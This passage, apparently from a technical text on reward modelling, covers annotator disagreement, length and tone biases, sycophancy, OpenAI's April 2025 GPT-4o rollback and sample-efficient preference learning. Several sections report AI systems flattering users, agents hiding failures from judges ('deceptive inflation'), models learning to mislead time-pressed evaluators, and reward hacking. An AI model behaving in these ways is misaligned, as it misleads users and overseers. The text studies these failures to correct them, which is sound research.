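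A designer can use the spread of scores to choose cautiously, ranking answers by a low percentile instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25 percent of cases. The version with fixed levels ranked the harmful answer higher in 32 percent of cases when using the average, but in only 13 percent when using the first percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent with either ranking, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

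Because comparisons leave the scale of the scores undetermined, they can't determine the size of the spread either. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two further questions about each answer: whether it passes a low quality threshold $\tau_1$, and whether it passes a high one $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values at which $\Phi$ equals the two pass rates, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

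Suppose "acceptable" is at 0 and "excellent" is at 2, and people judge a plain list of descaling steps and the same advice written as a comic poem:

| | Acceptable | Excellent | Average $\mu$ | Spread $s$ | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 98% | 2% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Comic poem | 84% | 50% | 2 | 2 | −0.6 |

The poem has the higher average, but the list is safer if the chatbot doesn't know who is asking.

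On RewardBench, models trained on MultiPref with these anchor questions scored 78.4 to 82.1 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for the same model without them. But on PPE-P, another benchmark, one of the anchored models scored 58.2 percent, below plain Bradley-Terry's 59.3 percent. The anchor labels came from another reward model or from AI judges instead of people, so some of the gain may be knowledge copied from stronger models, and the learned spread may partly reflect how predictable those judges are.

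In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reward models that predict a spread were much better than ordinary ones at recognising pairs that divide annotators. But the spread doesn't show why they disagree. The comic poem might have a large spread because people's tastes differ, or because its instructions are so hard to follow that everyone's judgement is erratic.

### Scoring for a particular person

When the designer knows who gave each label, the reward model can take the person as an input. In PAL, a method described in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), everyone's taste is a mixture of a few shared prototypes. Suppose there is one prototype for brevity and one for detail. A short answer scores 3 on brevity and 1 on detail, and a long one scores 1 and 4. If Ana's mixture is 80 percent brevity and Ben's is 80 percent detail, their scores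 are:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |
| Long answer | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 |

Training fits the prototypes and the mixtures jointly, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Both people's votes then help the model learn to recognize brevity and detail, instead of cancelling each other out.

Few people make enough comparisons to determine their own weights precisely. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, therefore writes each person's weights as a shared average plus a personal deviation, and limits the size of the deviation. Someone who has made only three choices gets a score close to the average. The limit also reduces the effect of a misclick among those three, which the model would otherwise learn as a preference.

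New users are even harder to model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that the original PAL stores a mixture for each person in the training data, so it has none for a new user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead trains a network to estimate a new person's weights from a few of their comparisons.

With personal scores, the chatbot can give answer A to the 60 percent who prefer it and B to the others. That doesn't help when the chatbot has to treat everyone the same way, as with a common rule about which requests to refuse. The developer then still has to choose how to combine people's preferences, and using Bradley-Terry training settles that choice by default.

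### Telling errors from differences in values

Whether to correct a disagreement or preserve it depends on its cause, and one anonymous label per annotator can't show the cause. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for comparisons that force people to pick a side. An even split has at least three possible explanations, which extra questions can separate:

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
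|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The gap between the first two rates measures how much of the disagreement lasts:

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where each $D$ is a rate of disagreement. The quantity $\tau$ is the variance between people's average votes, counting a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1. If two people disagree on 37 percent of pairs, as Anthropic's researchers and annotators did, and one person asked twice disagrees on 10 percent, then lasting differences account for 27 of the 37 points.

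The result assumes that people don't remember their first answer and that those without a preference choose at random. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data with 512 ordinary votes per pair, whereas most real datasets have only one. A designer can still average the two rates over many similar pairs, such as those that compare a table with plain text. The repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for checking annotators would supply the second rate.

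Full rankings also show which preferences each annotator holds together. In the example with three answers, pooled votes show that 40 percent prefer B to A and 40 percent prefer C to A, but not that these are the same people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work that recommends three-way or otherwise richer feedback for this reason.

A lasting disagreement can come from a mistake rather than a difference in values. An annotator who misread the instructions will repeat the same error, and one who wrongly believes that vinegar damages kettles will keep marking down answers that recommend it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests that disagreement from mistakes or unclear guidelines usually goes away once these are corrected, while disagreement from beliefs and experience doesn't. So a designer can explain the facts and the instructions,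 then ask again. If an annotator still prefers the same answer, that vote should count as a preference.

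## Errors that favour the wrong properties

Combining annotators' labels doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share, such as preferring the longer of two answers. The reward model then learns this preference as if it were part of the task.

### How the reward comes to pay for length

Suppose annotators judge answers to the kettle question by their correctness $c$ and, without meaning to, by their length $L$ in hundreds of words:

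$$\text{judgement} = c + 0.5\,L$$

The designer wants a reward equal to $c$. A Bradley-Terry model with these two features learns weights of 1 and 0.5 instead, because those weights predict the annotators' choices best:

| | Correctness | Length | Intended reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Padded answer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

More comparisons make the estimate of the length weight more precise but don't correct it. If the two answers in each pair differ by one unit on both features, in random directions, the standard error of the length weight is about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. A policy trained on this reward can gain a point by fixing a mistake or, more easily, by adding 200 words.

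Length can earn a reward even if annotators ignore it. Suppose they rate answers only by correctness, but the reward model can't recognise correctness and can measure only length. If each extra hundred words in the training data goes with 0.3 more correctness, a regression on the ratings gives length a weight of 0.3. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because length gets the credit for a feature missing from the model. If annotators also favour length, the two effects add up:

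$$w_L = b + g = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$$

Here $b$ is the annotators' own bias and $g$ is the rise in correctness that goes with length in the data. $g$ helps predict ratings of similar answers, but it fails once a policy starts padding its answers, because padding adds length without correctness. Ratings and lengths alone don't show how much of the 0.8 comes from $b$ and how much from $g$.

### Length, layout and tone

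Researchers can isolate a feature by changing it while keeping the rest of the answer the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They compared each result with a second rewrite that lacked the added feature, so both versions carried the same traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the preferences of four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

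The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5 percent of cases and the longer version in 60.1 percent. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time, and for jargon and vagueness they did so more than half the time. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference but at +0.36 with reward model preference.

The reward models had therefore learned some preferences that their annotators did not share. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one answer contained it, but when the rewrites isolated the jargon, people liked it less. A plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. People did prefer lists, however, and the reward models' preferences differed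 from theirs in only about 15 percent of those cases.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, padded or not. An older model favoured the padded version, while several recent ones penalised it so much that they sometimes preferred the shorter incorrect answer. The developers of these recent models had selected the training data to remove the preference for length.

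All five models also gave higher scores to answers with a confident tone. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers to factual and reasoning questions. When the correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. When both answers were wrong, the models gave the higher score to the one stated without doubt, so a policy trained on their scores would learn not to express uncertainty.

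The order of options matters too. Fein and colleagues varied the position of the correct option in lists of possible answers and found differences of 2 to 28 percent. An annotator may likewise favour whichever answer is on the left. This habit biases the labels if one chatbot's answers always appear there. Assigning sides at random turns it into noise, which more labels can average out.

### Agreement with the user

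Sycophancy is the tendency to seek a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief. To look for its source, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They coded each feature as 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer had more of it, and used logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from these codes.

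This model predicted 71.3 percent of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points (a weight of 0.24). Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but an answer cannot both be truthful and match the user's beliefs when the user is wrong.

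Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether agreeable answers score higher than accurate ones. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a plain correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer won 45 percent of the time. People also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was deliberately severe, because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

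A weakness of the regression is that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore graded both how much an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points:

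| Dataset | Annotators | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and in all three datasets the two answers usually agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators' preferences don't support the simple claim that human feedback teaches flattery. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because its users favoured agreement most where it was least appropriate. A language model graded the answers and matched human judgements about 92 percent of the time, so small gaps such as −2.3 are uncertain.

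Reward models can learn to favour agreement with the user even from examples where agreeing was appropriate. If most users in the data are right, agreement correlates with correctness, as length did in the example above, and the model may reward it even when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues found signs of this in current reward models. They selected questions that each model had answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to the user's answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

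### Results the judge can't see

An annotator who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that people compare the returns they expect, given what they saw:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{what the judge saw of } A] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{what the judge saw of } B]\big)$$

Here $G$ is the true return, and the expectation uses the judge's beliefs, which may be wrong. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training recovers the judge's estimates instead of the true returns.

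In their examples, an agent installs software and the judge reads only the log. The values below are made up for illustration, and not attempting the installation is worth 0:

| What the agent does | What the log shows | True return | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails and leaves the error visible | An error | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |
| Succeeds with normal logging | Nothing | 5 | 1 |
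| Succeeds with a long, tedious log | Proof of success | 3 | 3 |

In the task shown in the first two rows, the judge thinks an empty log means a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 percent chance that the agent never tried, which gives an expected value of $0.1 \times (-6) = -0.6$. Hiding the error therefore looks much better than showing it, although it is worse. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In the task shown in the last two rows, the judge thinks an empty log means success only 20 percent of the time, so the agent learns to produce a tedious log to prove its work, which they call overjustification.

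They prove that if the policy that looks best to the judge is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the judge, then the policy that looks best must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that a given situation always looks the same to the judge.

People can also miss mistakes when their time is limited. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18.3 points for programs, while the models barely became more accurate.

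Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by including the judge's beliefs in the reward model. This produced the best policy in three of four small tests with simulated judges, while ordinary training never did. They attribute one success to luck, because the comparisons still left several reward functions possible. The method also requires knowing what the judge believes, but small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result if the comparisons would determine the returns under the correct beliefs.

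### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, a reward based on users' votes contributed to a sycophantic update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version, which finished rolling out on 25 April, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

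OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

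The checks before launch missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small group of users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials use thumbs votes as one of their measures, so they partly repeated the signal behind the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user results, a decision the company later called wrong.

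By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early test phase and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

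OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A user who votes right after an answer can't yet know whether the advice will turn out well. But long-term satisfaction may have some of the same bias. In the experiments in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Votes also come only from users who choose to vote.

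### Better questions and better-balanced data

Annotators can only correct errors they can notice. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had no internet access, so they couldn't look up whether a persuasive answer was true. Giving annotators sources, more time or a tool that points out mistakes reduces the bias at its origin. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on the full record, or letting annotators ask the agent about what they can't see.

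Preference labels also depend on who gives them and what instructions they receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena users may choose what they like, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study different values, may give more thought to values when they choose. This could explain why Community Alignment annotators favour agreement less, though the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

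Changing the reward model's input can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues prefixed each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the Claude 2 reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers from several candidates.

Designers can also balance the data they already have. If the longer answer wins 70 percent of the time, they can give more weight to pairs in which the shorter one wins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance separately for valid and invalid claims, for different topics, and for users who do or don't welcome disagreement, because data that is balanced overall could still favour agreement in the cases that need correction.

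Bharadwaj and colleagues add new examples instead. They take a comparison in which neither answer has the unwanted feature, have a language model add the feature to the rejected answer, and keep the original winner. This gives the reward model many training examples in which the answer with the feature loses. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

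Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Before the correction, the reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less, so the correction went too far. This kind of correction is likely to do so because the feature appears only in losing answers, so the model learns to penalise it even if the designer only wants it to be irrelevant.

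### Removing a feature from the score

A designer can leave the data alone and subtract the effect of a known nuisance feature:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,L(y)$$

Simple counts are enough to measure some features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text. In the kettle example, $\lambda = 0.5$ would recover correctness exactly, but a real designer doesn't know the right value.

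Another approach gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the annotators' choices, but only the quality score is later used to train the policy. Because many ways of splitting the sum fit equally well, training also needs a rule for the split, such as keeping the quality score uncorrelated with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs of this kind among other published remedies.

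Fein and colleagues remove the feature inside the reward model. They average the network's internal activations for padded correct answers and for concise ones, and the difference between the averages gives a direction $p$ of length 1 that represents padding. Before the last layer calculates the score, they remove this direction from the activations $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the length bias on the mathematics problems, both in the model that scored padded answers higher and in the ones that scored them lower. The same method made the models penalise expressed uncertainty less, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed between 69.3 and 70.1 percent. It didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other losses.

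Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens, four times each. With the highest penalty, these were the average changes:

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

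With the length penalty, the model became more confident, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A designer who checked only length and accuracy would have thought the penalty worked. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and many reward models already prefer confident answers. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which suggests the penalty caused the increase in confidence.

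A separate analysis looked at 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A preference for short answers could therefore also encourage sycophancy, though the penalty did not significantly change it here.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works and found that none reported enough to rule out such a shift. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't rule it out, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Designers have to examine the answers a policy produces under the new reward, and measure features such as confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

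### Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling

Designers can subtract only the features they know about. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to make a reward model rely less on superficial features without naming them. An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers and adds them up with positive and negative weights. Their method, BNRM, builds the score from factors that can't be negative:

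$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\; \Phi_k \ge 0$$

Here $\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in the answer, and $\Phi_k$ is the value of that factor, which is the same for all answers. BNRM learns a probability distribution for each. Its loss combines the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty for moving these distributions away from a prior that favours small values. A factor therefore gets a substantial weight only if it explains enough of the choices.

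Suppose one factor responds to clear instructions and another to decorative formatting. A plain answer has strengths of 2 and 1 on these factors, and a decorated one has strengths of 1 and 4. If both factors have a value of 1, the decorated answer wins 5 to 3. If training reduces the value of decoration to 0.05, the plain answer wins 2.05 to 1.2.

Duan and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 40,000 comparisons. BNRM raised its accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.8 to 74.2 percent and on RewardBench from 64.5 to 72.5 percent. On test pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 with ordinary training to 0.123 with BNRM. BNRM raised the RewardBench score of a much stronger reward model with 8 billion parameters only from 93.1 to 93.6 percent.

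A policy trained with the larger BNRM model also did better than the original chatbot in a small human evaluation. Two experts compared their answers to 50 prompts, and the new policy won 51 percent of the comparisons and tied 18 percent. On standard tests with two starting models, the share of correctly followed instructions rose from 72.8 to 78.2 percent and from 44.9 to 52.4 percent, but accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 77.2 to 74.7 percent and from 72.5 to 60.7 percent.

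BNRM has no information about which factors are legitimate. It can suppress a feature that explains few choices, such as an accidental pattern in a small dataset. But if annotators consistently add half a point for every hundred words, length explains many choices, and the method is likely to keep it. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that BNRM can remove a bias that most annotators share.

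### When the feature is partly legitimate

Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information. In the first example, annotators overvalued length by 0.5 points per hundred words, but correctness also rose by 0.3 points with each hundred words. The learned reward, $c + 0.5L$, therefore rises by 0.8 points per hundred words on average. A designer who subtracts $0.8L$ to make reward and length uncorrelated is left with $c - 0.3L$:

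| | Correctness | Length | Learned reward | After subtracting 0.8 per hundred words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Padded answer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Thorough answer | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The correction rightly lowers the padded answer's rank, but it also ranks the thorough answer below the short one, even though the thorough answer is the most correct. Zero correlation between reward and length is therefore the wrong goal when length and quality are related.

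The correlation can also mislead if a designer calculates it across different prompts. A question about tax law needs a longer answer than a greeting, but the policy only has to choose among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that reduced the average size of the correlation across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. After the correction, all four recent reward models favoured shorter answers among those to the same prompt, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

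Counterfactual pairs are a better test because they change the feature and try to keep everything else the same. If people still prefer the longer of two responses with the same information, they prefer length itself; otherwise, length was a sign of something else. When Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements of features in isolation, people still liked lists but lost much of their liking for jargon.

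Such pairs are hard to make. A language model that lengthens an answer may add useful detail or new errors, and one that removes jargon may also remove precision. A second rewrite controls for some of these changes, but not for those that always come with the feature. Even a perfect pair shows only what people prefer, and the designer still has to decide whether the reward should include that preference. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, people chose the flattering version about half the time, but that doesn't establish how much the reward should favour flattery.

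No single weight is right for confidence or agreement, because both should raise an answer's score when the claim is true and lower it when the claim is false. The reward model therefore has to estimate whether the claim is true before it can score the tone. Counterfactual pairs can train it to do this if they vary the truth of the claim as well as the tone, but someone has to establish which claims are true.

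## Learning from few judgements

Many remedies for noise and bias need extra human work, such as trusted labels, repeated questions or pairs that isolate one feature. But people can judge only a small part of what a system does. The robot arm sends 36,000 commands an hour. In the same hour, someone who takes five seconds per comparison can judge 720 pairs of clips, and each answer provides at most one bit of information. The choice of which pairs to show people therefore matters a great deal.

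### Why coverage matters more than count

Suppose people's true weights are 1 for each unit of progress and −0.5 for each collision, and the two clips in a pair differ by one unit of progress or by one collision, never both. The last two columns give the standard error of each learned weight:

| Comparisons | Pairs that vary progress | Pairs that vary collisions | Error for progress | Error for collisions |
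|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.07 | No limit |

A hundred balanced comparisons determine the collision weight more than twice as precisely as a thousand lopsided ones. If both options in every pair have the same number of collisions, more comparisons don't help determine the weight.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that training picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned weights $\hat w$ and the true weights $w^*$ then satisfy

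$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top}$$

On the right-hand side, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features, $C$ is a constant and $B$ is the largest size the weights may have. $\gamma$ is small when scores can lie far apart, because people's choices are then nearly certain and reveal little about the exact difference. The small positive number $\lambda$ keeps the formula usable when some features have no data. Ignoring $\lambda$, halving the right-hand side takes four times as many comparisons.

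The left-hand side measures the error in the weights, but it counts each direction only as much as the data cover it. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the compared pairs differed on each feature. For the first row of the table, the squared error on the left is

$$0.99\,(\text{error for progress})^2 + 0.01\,(\text{error for collisions})^2$$

so the bound allows an error about ten times as large for collisions as for progress. If the pairs never vary collisions, the second term disappears and the comparisons place no limit on that error.

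### Why a cautious estimate helps

Training a policy makes poor coverage worse, because the policy looks for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour whose score is mostly luck. In the first row of the table, only ten comparisons concern collisions. If people happen to choose the clip with the extra collision in six of the ten, the learned weight for collisions is $\log(6/4)$, or about +0.4. There is a 13 percent chance that they do so at least six times. Consider two policies under this reward:

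| Policy | Progress | Collisions | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Reckless | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

The learned reward is higher for the reckless policy. Subtracting two standard errors reverses the order, because the data contain much less information about collisions than about progress.

Zhu and colleagues make this precise by scoring each policy with the least favourable weights that the error bound allows. They construct a problem with four actions in which trusting the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however large the number of comparisons $n$. The loss from the cautious estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy's behaviour well, because poor coverage of bad behaviour lowers the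 scores of policies that should lose anyway. However, the cautious estimate also rejects excellent behaviour that the data don't cover.

Designers can't easily calculate the least favourable reward with a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near familiar behaviour.

### Choosing informative questions

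Designers can also improve coverage by asking for judgements where the data has gaps. For a linear reward, the error bound suggests comparing the two options whose feature difference the earlier pairs cover worst. In the lopsided dataset, that means asking about collisions.

A neural network has no fixed list of features to check, so designers usually train several reward models and look at their predictions. They can pick the pair with the most uncertain average prediction (entropy), the pair on which the models differ most (disagreement), or the pair whose answer should teach them most about the model's parameters $\theta$ (information gain). Information gain is

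$$I(\theta; y) = H\big(\text{average prediction}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{each model's prediction}\big)$$

where $y$ is the annotator's answer and $H$ is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for certainty. With two reward models, the measures can rank pairs differently:

| Predicted chance that A wins | Entropy of the average | Difference between models | Information gain |
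|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0 points | 0.00 |
| 30% and 70% | 1.00 | 40 points | 0.12 |
| 55% and 95% | 0.81 | 40 points | 0.17 |
| 5% and 95% | 1.00 | 90 points | 0.71 |

The first and last pairs have the same entropy, but both models give even odds on the first, so its answer can't show which model is right.

Experiments give active questioning mixed support. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, using each to choose 60 questions for simulated robots. Information gain was the only measure for choosing questions that did at least as well as random selection with all five. The paper's own method, which tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions of the network's parameters, usually predicted new choices best. But policies trained on the different reward models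 performed about equally well, so better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour. The annotators in these experiments were simulated. With labels from many real people, none of the methods predicted choices well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to the people's differing preferences.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain for chatbots. The team, at Google DeepMind, updated a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons, and chose pairs of answers using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the chatbot matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. Part of the gain comes from continuous updating, because the labels then apply to answers the current language model writes. A larger reward model trained on human feedback provided the labels in place of people,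 and it also judged the final answers. The team expects, by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving in labels at one million labels.

### Reusing experience when the reward changes

Early in training, a robot moves almost at random, so the reward model learns little from people's comparisons of its clips. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore has the robot explore for 10,000 steps before people compare any clips. The robot earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips they compare show varied behaviour.

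PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Learning algorithms that store past actions and train on them repeatedly need less new experience, but the stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update. If an update changes how the reward model scores collisions, the new scoring applies to all the robot's stored collisions without any new labels.

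In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward and performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained directly on that reward. Even with 2,100 comparisons, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method performed worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward. In the hardest task, a four-legged walk, PEBBLE's exploration and recalculated rewards both improved results. Choosing questions with uncertain answers also helped in that task, but not in the two easier ones.

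The researchers also trained robots using their own judgements. They needed 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot a backflip, while Christiano and colleagues needed 900. They taught a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. In another task, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's handwritten reward walked on one leg and still got the maximum score. The researchers used 200 comparisons to teach it to use both legs. Each behaviour took at most an hour of human time, but the trainers were experts in the method, so the numbers may not hold for ordinary annotators.

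### Letting the model label the rest

Stored experience contains far more pairs than people can judge. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward model label some of them itself. If the model predicts a winner with a probability above a threshold, that prediction becomes a pseudo-label, which the model trains on like a human answer. The threshold was 0.99 or 0.999, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to a difference in predicted reward of 4.6 or 6.9.

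SURF also cuts shorter clips out of each labelled pair and gives them the original label, on the assumption that slightly shifting a clip rarely changes a person's preference. Both additions improved PEBBLE, especially with only 50 or 100 comparisons. In a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500.

Pseudo-labels can't correct a mistake that the reward model makes confidently. If the model has by chance learned a positive weight for collisions, it will give confident pseudo-labels to clips with many collisions, and training on those labels will strengthen the mistake. Park and colleagues used a simulated annotator that never made errors, so their experiments hardly test this risk.

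### Learning about behaviour before asking for preferences

Pretraining can leave less for people's labels to determine. Reward models for chatbots start from a language model that already represents the content of an answer, so the comparisons don't have to teach it to read. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues applied a similar idea to recorded robot behaviour:

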